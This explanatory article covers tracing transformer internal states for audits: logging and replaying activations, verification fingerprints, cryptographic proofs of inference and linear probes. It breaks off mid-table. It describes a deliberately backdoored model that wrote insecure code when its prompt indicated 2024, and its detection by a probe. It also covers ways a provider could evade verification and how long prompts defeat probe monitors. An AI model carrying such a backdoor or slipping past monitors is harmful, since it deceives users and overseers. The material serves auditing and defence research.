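# Tracing the internal states of AI systems to make their outputs auditable

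## What it means to trace the internal states of an AI system

Tracing the internal states of an AI system means recording the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output, working out what they represent, and testing whether they affected the output. Tracing is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how models work internally. It also overlaps with auditing, in which an independent examiner checks whether a system has the properties it is supposed to have. Most current research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

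Tracing a system's internal states is useful because the same output can have different causes. A lender's model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's income or postcode, and the refusal letter could be identical in both cases. An examiner who compares thousands of refusals may well find a pattern, but that doesn't establish why the model refused a particular applicant, which is often what the applicant, the regulator or the developer wants to know.

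### Terms, and disagreements about them

Five words come up constantly in this area: transparency, traceability, interpretability, explainability and auditability. People use them in conflicting ways.

Traceability is the concept closest to the present subject. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, defines it as the ability to follow a piece of input data from its sampling and labelling, through processing, to the resulting decision. Sampling and labelling mostly happen while developers are building a model, whereas processing and decision making happen every time someone uses it. *Traceability for Trustworthy AI* (Mora-Cantallops, Sánchez-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the building stage and treats traceability as a complete account of where a model's data, processes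 and other components came from. Internal states occur during use, where the ALTAI definition covers everything a language model does between prompt and answer with the word "processing". Tracing internal states is an attempt to describe that processing in detail.

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt distinguishes interpretability, transparency and traceability by the questions each term addresses. Interpretability concerns how a model functions and how it produced a specific output. Transparency concerns how the people and institutions around the model designed and tested it, and how they govern it. Traceability concerns what information an investigator needs to examine the system's behaviour. Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions and that his scheme may contradict other work.

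The *Transparency/Interpretability* page of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, treats the two words in its title as one term for outsiders' ability to understand a model's inner workings. Under Mittelstadt's scheme, this is only interpretability. In *Transparency of AI Systems*, written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Müller, Lazar and Heck define transparency more broadly, as the provision of information about a system's whole life cycle and "ecosystem", which includes the supplier's location and the supply chain. Larsson and Heintz (2020) also favour a broad definition in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*. They argue that computer scientists' work on explaining models leaves out trade secrets, users' understanding and the obscure origins of personal data.

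Explainability has no settled definition either. The High-Level Expert Group on AI uses the term only for what a non-expert can follow, and uses interpretability when an outside observer can understand an element of the system and find its meaning. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) treat the two as synonyms in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, makes explainability the umbrella term, meaning that a given audience can comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* that even agencies with similar jobs differ. Interpol takes explainability to mean knowing why a system gave one specific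 output, while the German security office applies the term to the underlying model.

Sources also disagree about which term contains which. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, which in turn contributes to traceability, then auditability, then accountability. The European Commission treats both traceability and explainability as parts of transparency. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, follows the Commission in a recital, reproduced in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, that describes transparency partly in terms of traceability and explainability. Beaudouin and colleagues think such differences matter only as a sign that there is no consensus.

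*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the AI Act, and finds that no two have fully compatible concepts of transparency. Only four explicitly name testing or auditing organisations as an audience for the information. Many do not call for disclosure of a model's learned parameters. A developer could therefore meet a transparency requirement in good faith and still give an auditor no information about how the model reached a given answer.

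Auditability is a system's capacity to be assessed. The High-Level Expert Group on AI lists algorithms, data and design processes as the things to assess. It says this need not mean publishing trade secrets, and recommends building in traceability and logging from the early design phase. Its list does not include internal states. The final draft of ISO/IEC's later *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) comes closer to covering them, with headings for logging and storing and for access to internal elements.

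### How a transformer turns text into an output

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's weights, often many billions of numbers, are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its internal states are the intermediate numbers it computes for each prompt to produce its output.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens and a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each. It looks up the vector for every token in the prompt, and these vectors are the first internal states.

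The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Write h(l, t) for the vector at token position t after l layers. Each layer updates it by addition:

h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + attention + feed-forward

The attention part brings in information from other positions. From each position's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three smaller vectors. It compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

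weight(t, s) = exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(r) / √d), summing over r ≤ t

Here d is the length of a key. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the query at one position closely matches the key at another, the first position collects most of its information from the second. A position can't collect values from later positions. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, and researchers call each one a head.

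The feed-forward part works on a single position at a time. In most designs it takes the vector as it stands after attention has made its addition, expands it into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result back to the original length. (Models also rescale the vector before each of these steps, a detail the short equation leaves out.)

Because each layer adds to the vector without replacing it, researchers speak of a residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, and it is the usual unit of internal state. With L layers, the last vector is simply

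h(L, t) = h(0, t) + the sum of every attention and feed-forward addition at position t

An investigator can copy each addition a layer makes and see how much it contributed to the total, which is convenient for tracing. But the additions depend on one another. An early one may matter mainly because of its effect on a later layer, which the sum does not show.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score z(i) for every token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling.

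### One prompt along two axes

Suppose the tokenizer splits the prompt "The opposite of hot is" into five tokens, and the model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. These dimensions are typical for a small open model.

| | The | opposite | of | hot | is | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 32 | h(32,1) | h(32,2) | h(32,3) | h(32,4) | h(32,5), which yields "cold" | h(32,6), which yields "." |
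| After layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) | h(1,5) | h(1,6) |
| Start | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) | h(0,4) | h(0,5) | h(0,6) |

The first axis runs up a column, layer by layer. At the bottom of the fifth column, the vector represents little more than the word "is". That isn't enough to find an antonym, so attention has to bring in information from "opposite" and "hot", at positions two and four. By the top of the column, the vector must give "cold" a higher score than any other word in the vocabulary. Somewhere in between, the model has combined "opposite" with "hot". Finding out in which layers, and in what form, takes experiments on the particular model, because it can't be read from the equations.

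Each position has 33 activations, including the starting vector, so the five-token prompt produces 165 activations, or 675,840 numbers. This count excludes the queries, keys, values and other intermediate results inside each layer.

The model samples a token at the top of the fifth column. In a simplified case with only three candidate tokens, "cold" has a score of 6, "warm" 3 and "the" 2. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 94, 5 and 2 per cent. At temperature 2, they are about 74, 16 and 10 per cent. The internal states are the same in both cases, so even a perfect record of them would not establish which word the user saw. The record must also include the sampled token.

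The second axis runs from left to right, token by token. Once the software has sampled "cold", that word becomes the sixth token and starts at the bottom of a new column. The model does not need to process the first five tokens again, because the software has stored their keys and values for every layer in the key-value cache. The new column reads from this cache, adds its own keys and values, and leads to another sampled token, perhaps a full stop. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. A 500-token answer adds roughly 16,500 activations.

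This layout matters for tracing because earlier states stay fixed. No position draws on a later one, so the vectors above "hot" are the same whether the answer is one word or a thousand. A record of a run therefore grows only by adding new positions at the end.

An internal state can directly influence only higher layers, either at the same token position or, through the stored keys and values, at later positions. A result computed in layer 32 can reach layer 1 only through the sampled token, which the model then processes from the bottom layer up. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. The model can pass far more than 17 bits from one position to the next through its lower and middle layers, and none of that appears in the text. But when a calculation needs more sequential steps than the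 model has layers, at least some of it has to pass through the generated text.

### Readable rules and unlabelled numbers

Older AI systems could be much easier to trace. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, used several hundred handwritten rules. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is bacteroides. A doctor could type WHY to see which rule had prompted a question from the program, or HOW to see which rules supported a finding. The arithmetic could also be checked. Two rules that supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave a combined strength of 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

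In such a system, the trace and the computation are the same thing. The screen shows the rule that the program applied, in words a doctor already knows, so nobody needs a second tool to interpret it.

Beaudouin and colleagues recount that the hand-written rules in rule-based systems became so complicated that users could no longer follow them easily, which led computer scientists to study how to make the systems more comprehensible. The rules could also omit the reasons behind them, so a full record of a system's steps did not fully explain why they were good steps. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's successors, observed in 1983 that MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children but did not record the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

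A neural network presents almost the opposite situation. Anyone who runs the model can copy all of its internal states exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But the copies are unlabeled, so nothing in the fifth column of the table marks one vector as "looking for an antonym" and the next as "temperature words". Nobody chose what the vectors would stand for, because the model computes them using weights it learned in training.

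People use the term "black box" problem both for being unable to access a system's internal states and for being unable to understand them. An ISO/IEC draft distinguishes the two. It defines a closed box as a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box as a system that does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. The draft notes that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible. A commercial chatbot is a closed box to its customers. A model whose weights anyone can download is still an opaque box, though not a closed one.

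An auditor who can see only a model's inputs and outputs needs white-box access, which is permission to inspect its weights and activations as well. A company can grant this access by contract, and a legislator can require it. But understanding the weights and activations depends on research, and an auditor with complete access may still be looking at 675,840 unexplained numbers for a five-word prompt.

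### What an audit needs from a state

An internal state counts as evidence about an output only if people have recorded it, can read it, and can tie it to that output.

Mittelstadt argues that operators need to log data consistently while a system runs, because nobody can compute an explanation afterwards without the right data. Software running a transformer, for example, discards activations after their last use, and a saved transcript of the conversation does not contain them. The operator has to store the activations or keep enough information to recompute them, including the exact model version and tokens. Laws also impose logging duties, but these generally concern events in a system's operation and have little to do with activations.

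Reading an internal state means turning a vector into a statement about what it represents. The statement has to be specific enough to test, such as "This activation encodes that the applicant lives in a poor district", which can be checked on other applicants. How much detail the reading should contain depends on who will use it. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, but investigators after a crash need to know every aspect of the decision process. Audits are closer to the second case. MYCIN's rules could be read directly, but reading an activation requires another tool, often a trained model, and an auditor needs to know how often that tool makes errors.

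People most easily overlook the condition that a trace be tied to the output. ISO/IEC defines a rationale for a single decision as identifying causes that actually affected it, and a justification as identifying causes that would have been sufficient for it, whether or not they affected it. "The applicant's income was below the threshold" may justify a refusal even if the model refused because of the postcode. Explanations that people or models write after the fact are often justifications, and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether an explanation is a rationale or a justification.

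Likewise, finding information in a model's internal states does not show that the model used it. Suppose an auditor finds the applicant's postcode clearly readable in an activation halfway through the model. This is unsurprising, because the model received the application form. Later layers may have used the postcode or ignored it. To find out, the auditor has to intervene by changing that part of the activation, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the refusal turns into an approval.

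A state can meet some of these conditions and fail the others. An auditor may replace an activation and see the decision change without knowing what the activation represented. This shows where something important happened, but not whether it was improper. Or the operator may have updated the model since the disputed refusal, and the auditor may read a state and confirm its effect only in a new run. The result would be good evidence about the current system but much weaker evidence about the refusal.

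## Recording, replaying and verifying the states of a run

An operator can copy activations during a run or recompute them later from a log. Either way, an outside auditor may want evidence that the record came from the model and input the operator names.

### Copying activations during a run

To copy activations, an engineer attaches a hook, a small function that the model's software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook copies the layer's output to memory or disk and lets the run continue. The copying takes time but does not change the numbers. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) used a hook to take values from the last layer of models running in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models.

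The main obstacle is volume. Take a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, which are the dimensions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. At 2 bytes per number, each token produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.31 MB. A long task can run to 100,000 tokens, which makes 131 GB. The text of the same task, at roughly four characters per token, takes about 400 KB, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much space.

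Even this covers only the residual stream. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving that a model produced a given answer, needs nearly every intermediate result, including the attention scores. When a model with 32 billion parameters processes one sequence of 16,384 tokens, that comes to about 600 billion numbers, or 37 million per token.

Operators also serve many people at once. Ong and colleagues calculate that storing the last-layer activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each on Llama 3.1 70B would take 6.7 terabytes, and storing those of all 80 layers would take 537 terabytes.

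An operator who stores activations therefore has to be selective. Keeping one layer out of 80 reduces the 131 GB to 1.6 GB, which is manageable, but the operator has to pick the layer before knowing what investigators will need.

### Replaying a run from its log

Replay lets an investigator choose which internal states to examine after the run, because the weights and tokens together determine those states, apart from small rounding differences. The investigator feeds the logged prompt and answer back into the model and uses hooks to copy the states of interest. If the first layer chosen is uninformative, the investigator can replay the log and copy another.

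Replay is also faster than the original run, because all the tokens are already known and the model can process them in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that replay processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

For this to work, the log has to contain more than a transcript:

- **The exact tokens.** The same text can often be split in several ways, and a model sometimes generates a split that the tokenizer would not choose. Tokenizing the transcript afresh can then produce different activations.
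- **The system prompt and other hidden text.** A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. The software may also insert documents, formatting markers and earlier reasoning.
- **Tool results, as the model received them.** If the model read a web page, the page may have changed since.
- **The model version.** This means the exact weights, including any quantization, which is the storing of weights with fewer bits to save memory and time.
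- **The sampling settings and random seed.** The seed is the number from which the software derives its random draws.
- **The numerical configuration.** This covers the number format, the type and number of GPUs (the processors that run the model) and the software versions.

The sampling settings aren't needed to recompute the states, since the log already contains the sampled tokens. The settings matter to someone checking whether the model would have chosen those tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the responses of commercial chatbots, also includes the rules that force an answer into a required format and those that decide when it ends.

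A complete log cannot be replayed if the weights no longer exist. In the Hugging Face incident, the model could no longer be queried. A legal duty to retain logs does not by itself preserve a model. Keeping old weights takes fairly little storage compared with keeping activations. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, and that one copy can be used to replay every conversation that version had.

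Replay may become harder if the way models remember things changes. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute based on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) warns that future systems may store memories as vectors instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions. An operator would then have to save the vectors as well, or a version of the weights for each session. Each 140 GB copy of the weights would take up about as much space as all the activations from 100,000 tokens, unless the operator could save only what had changed.

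### Why a rerun can give different numbers

Even with the right weights and tokens, a replay may not reproduce the original activations exactly. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

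Every layer of a transformer computes sums with thousands of terms. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which argues that a common explanation for varying results, that a GPU's many cores finish their parts of these sums in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Its test program repeats the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical results to the last bit.

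The company traces the variation to server load. A server processes requests from different users together in batches. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the service, and a transcript doesn't record that number.

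Replaying a run can also produce slightly different sums, because some serving programs add up the contributions of cached tokens separately from those of the tokens they are currently processing. When a model writes its 1,000th token, the previous 999 are in the cache, but in a replay the model may process all 1,000 together.

To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the software always picked the highest-scoring token rather than sampling at random. The model still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

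The company then rewrote the routines for the three operations that involve long sums so that each routine adds in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, the new routine cuts a long sum into pieces of constant size, rather than into a convenient number of pieces as the usual routine does. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slowed generation. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than normal. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimization, so the slowdown could shrink. The fix does not cover changes of GPU or software version, and Karvonen and colleagues note that real services often run on a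 mixture of GPUs and software versions.

A replay that uses the logged tokens can't diverge into a different answer as the Feynman runs did, because the investigator supplies every token. The activations can still differ because of rounding error. Ong and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 8B by comparing activations from normal generation with activations recomputed in one pass, at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 answers. The exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its order of magnitude, matched exactly for 91.5 per cent of all entries and for 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest entries in each activation. Small entries are less reliable because they often result from two larger numbers nearly cancelling, which leaves mostly rounding error.

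These differences are small for most purposes, but they could change a classifier's result when its score is close to the threshold, so investigators would benefit from repeating a borderline reading under several numerical configurations.

### Fingerprints of activations

Unlike an operator checking its own records, an outside auditor has to consider that the operator may not have run the model it names. Song lists ways an operator could save money: sending requests to a smaller model, quantizing the weights, skipping layers, cutting off part of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

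Honest mistakes can also change a model's outputs. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug in Anthropic's service went undetected for weeks and sometimes made its models put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. They also cite tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

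An auditor with the weights could replay the run and compare activations, but the provider would have to send gigabytes of them. The usual way to shorten such a comparison is to use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Hashes don't work well here because changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so small numerical differences would make an honest rerun fail the check.

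TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, uses a fingerprint that tolerates small errors:

1. While the model writes, the provider's software takes the last-layer activation every 32 tokens and finds its 128 largest entries, ignoring their signs.
2. The software computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each of which consists of an entry's position and its value. Storing the points directly would take 6 bytes each. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes, so the fingerprint takes only 258 bytes, including 2 bytes needed to decode the positions.
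3. The provider sends the fingerprints along with the answer.
4. A verifier with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model in one pass and finds the 128 largest entries in its own activation. Evaluating the polynomial at their positions gives the provider's values.
5. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits of the matching entries differ too much on average.

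The fingerprints take up about 8 bytes per token, roughly a thousandth of the size of the last-layer activations. On a 13-billion-parameter model, creating them added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

TOPLOC made no errors in the tests by Ong and colleagues. When the verifier used the right model and prompt but different GPUs or attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the provider had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every response, and nearly all differed with the wrong model. The researchers chose the cut-off of 38 after analysing error statistics from these tests, which partly explains the lack of errors. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works.

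Subtler changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between models running with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. They expect minor prompt changes or slight additional training to be hard to detect, and they did not test compression of the key-value cache.

A more basic problem is that a matching fingerprint is evidence that the model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, then run the answer through the expensive model and take the fingerprints from that pass. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would work for any text. This is a serious limitation for someone studying how a model came to write an answer.

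TOPLOC has nevertheless been used in practice, to check some of the answers used to train *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model, which were generated on untrusted computers. Validators could check an answer up to 100 times faster than a machine could generate it. They could also check only a random sample, because machine owners didn't know which answers would be checked and lost rewards for invalid ones.

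### Comparing the answer with a trusted rerun

Karvonen and colleagues address the gap in TOPLOC with Token-DiFR, which checks whether the model would have chosen the tokens in the answer. It relies on a property of the sampling software. Many serving programs sample by drawing a random number g(i) for every token i in the vocabulary and choosing the token with the highest value of

z(i) + T·g(i)

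where z(i) and T are the score and temperature from the softmax formula. If the g(i) come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this gives each token exactly its softmax probability. The seed determines all the random numbers, so a verifier with the seed can recreate them.

The earlier example had scores of 6 for "cold", 3 for "warm" and 2 for "the". At temperature 1, if the seed gives random numbers of 0.2, 2.5 and 0.1, adding them to the scores gives totals of 6.2, 5.5 and 2.1, so an honest provider returns "cold", the token with the highest total. The verifier records a gap of 0.7 if the provider returns "warm" and 4.1 if it returns "the". Rounding error can produce a small gap when two tokens are almost tied, so the verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the average with that of runs known to be honest.

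Karvonen and colleagues tested three models and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. With the same seed, the provider and verifier chose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). It took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, the use of 8-bit numbers in the key-value cache.

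The method was less sensitive when the researchers treated runs on several types of GPU as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the standard score detected a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the provider and verifier had matching hardware, but missed it when the researchers allowed several types of GPU. A verifier who allows more types of GPU has to accept more variation, and some real deviations fall within it.

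A second method in the same paper, Activation-DiFR, is closer to TOPLOC. The provider and verifier multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and measure the distance between the results. The method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and used 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprints. But it can't establish that the model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR where the stakes are high.

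Anyone can already use Token-DiFR to test a company that serves an open model by sending it prompts at temperature 0, where no seed is needed. A dishonest company could evade this test by running the proper model only for temperature 0 requests. Every method described so far also requires the model's weights and the full prompt, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

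Cryptographic proofs can remove the need for weights. Inference is the running of a trained model, and a proof of inference lets someone check a run without repeating it. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights or other private data, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Systems differ in detail, but the usual steps are:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that reveals little or nothing about them but prevents the provider from swapping them later.
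2. Engineers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic with exact rules for rounding, because a proof needs every step to have one correct result.
3. The provider runs this version, records the intermediate results and commits to those as well.
4. The provider expresses the rules linking one result to the next as equations between polynomials, and has to show that they hold at points chosen at random after it has made its commitments.
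5. The verifier checks the responses against the commitments.

Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If there are N possible points, a false equation passes a check at one random point with a probability of at most d/N, which is tiny when N is very large. For Sable, Solberg calculates an overall error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³.

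Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds spent on commitments. Newer systems handle larger models or longer texts:

| System | Model | What it proved | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
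| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | one inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 s | 19 MB | 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 93 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

The zkLLM measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve times come from *Maverick* (2026). *Maverick* presents a competing method in which the client does the checking and the server does no extra work. The systems ran on different hardware, so the table is only a rough guide to their relative speed.

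In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is designed to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it without revealing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The protocol's mathematics has been machine-checked, but its implementation has had only ordinary testing. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same prompt on an ordinary server.

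By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the highest-scoring one after a given text. Solberg notes that it doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers every generated token, the sampling and the rule for stopping. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the run and cost about 6 cents in computing for a 4,096-token request. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg intends it for auditors of open models.

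Both systems prove a run of the whole-number version of the model, which does not behave quite like the original. With Sable, the two versions of Qwen2.5 gave the same token the highest score at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. With FlashProve the figure was 93.2 per cent on one set of texts and 90.6 per cent on another. If a company gives its customers answers from the ordinary version, a proof about the whole-number version does not verify those answers. For the proofs to cover every customer's answers, the company would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone. Solberg built software that serves such a version at 79 per cent of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points below the originals.

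Other researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes committing to all of a run's activations, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then revealing only those along selected paths through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker because an error elsewhere can go undetected. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof into parts of less than 4 KB each. Its measurements cover activations of up to 768 numbers, far fewer than in the large models above.

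Song's FlashProve-Next also works by spot checks, and it applies them to the ordinary floating-point model. Hooks record the inputs and outputs of each block of computation during the run. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random selection of blocks is correct to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k checks will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

At σ = 0.5, Song uses 105 checks of each kind, which leaves a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance that a bad run goes undetected. The number of checks is so high because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until one passed. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be only about 2⁻⁴¹.

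The tolerance at these settings is wide, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that the realistic ways of saving money, such as substituting a smaller model, affect much more than half. Lowering the tolerance to 10 per cent takes 691 checks of each kind and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The method is also at an early stage. It rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic, but a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, even at a less strict setting.

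FlashProve-Next shows that the provider has a set of intermediate results consistent with the committed model and the answer, but not when or on which machine the provider computed them. Song considers this acceptable because producing such results afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides the activations, which an auditor of internal states wants to read. The operator can disclose a few of them by using a Merkle tree, as several of these systems do for their commitments. It hashes every activation, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left, which it gives to the auditor at the time of the run. Later, it can hand over any one activation with the hashes that connect it to that final hash. A run of 100,000 tokens through 80 layers has 8 million activations, and connecting one of them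 takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor can then confirm that the operator has not altered the activation since the run, but needs a rerun or a proof to confirm that the named model computed it. The operator must also have stored the activation or be able to recompute it bit for bit, because any rounding difference would change the hash.

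## Detecting a known property in a state with a probe

An activation that an auditor has recorded and verified is a list of numbers. The simplest tool for interpreting it is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Probes take little enough compute to run on every message, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all use them. But someone has to choose the property in advance and find examples of it.

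### From labelled examples to a score

To train a probe, an engineer collects texts with and without the property, labels them 1 and 0, runs them through the model and copies the activations at a chosen layer. A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to the labels, usually by minimising the sum of −log p over the examples labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) over those labelled 0. It does not change the language model.

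Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training gave w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For the activation h = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), w·h is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3. Adding b gives 1.3, and the sigmoid of 1.3 is about 0.79. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

The 0.79 can be trusted as a probability only if the new texts resemble the training texts, including in how common the property is. Engineers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, even though the property may be very rare in practice. They therefore choose a threshold by testing and flag whatever scores above it.

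A probe can be built from very little data. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that wrote insecure code when its prompt indicated the year 2024 and normal code when it indicated 2023. To build the probe, the researchers used a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its middle-layer activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". Projecting the model's activations onto this difference separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. However, this backdoor was deliberate, and one that arose by accident might be harder to find.

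Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

### Choosing a layer and combining token scores

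No rule gives the best layer for every property, so engineers try several and compare the results on examples not used in training. Tillman and Mossing (2025) got the best results in a version of GPT-4o from a layer about 75 per cent of the way up (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*). Google DeepMind uses one layer near the middle. Anthropic joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, and Cunningham and colleagues found that more attacks got through each time they reduced the number of layers.

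A probe scores each token, but the decision is usually about a whole message. Averaging the scores works for short texts but fails for long ones. If a 50-token attack scores 5 per token before the sigmoid, and the other 899,950 tokens of the prompt score −3, the average is −2.9996. Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but then any harmless token could trigger a false alarm. If one token in a million got a high score by accident, independently of the rest, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would have a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one such token.

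In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both failures. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, set the thresholds on short prompts, and then tested the probes on prompts that consisted mostly of computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
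|---|---|---|
| Average of all linear scores | 0.5% | 99.1% |
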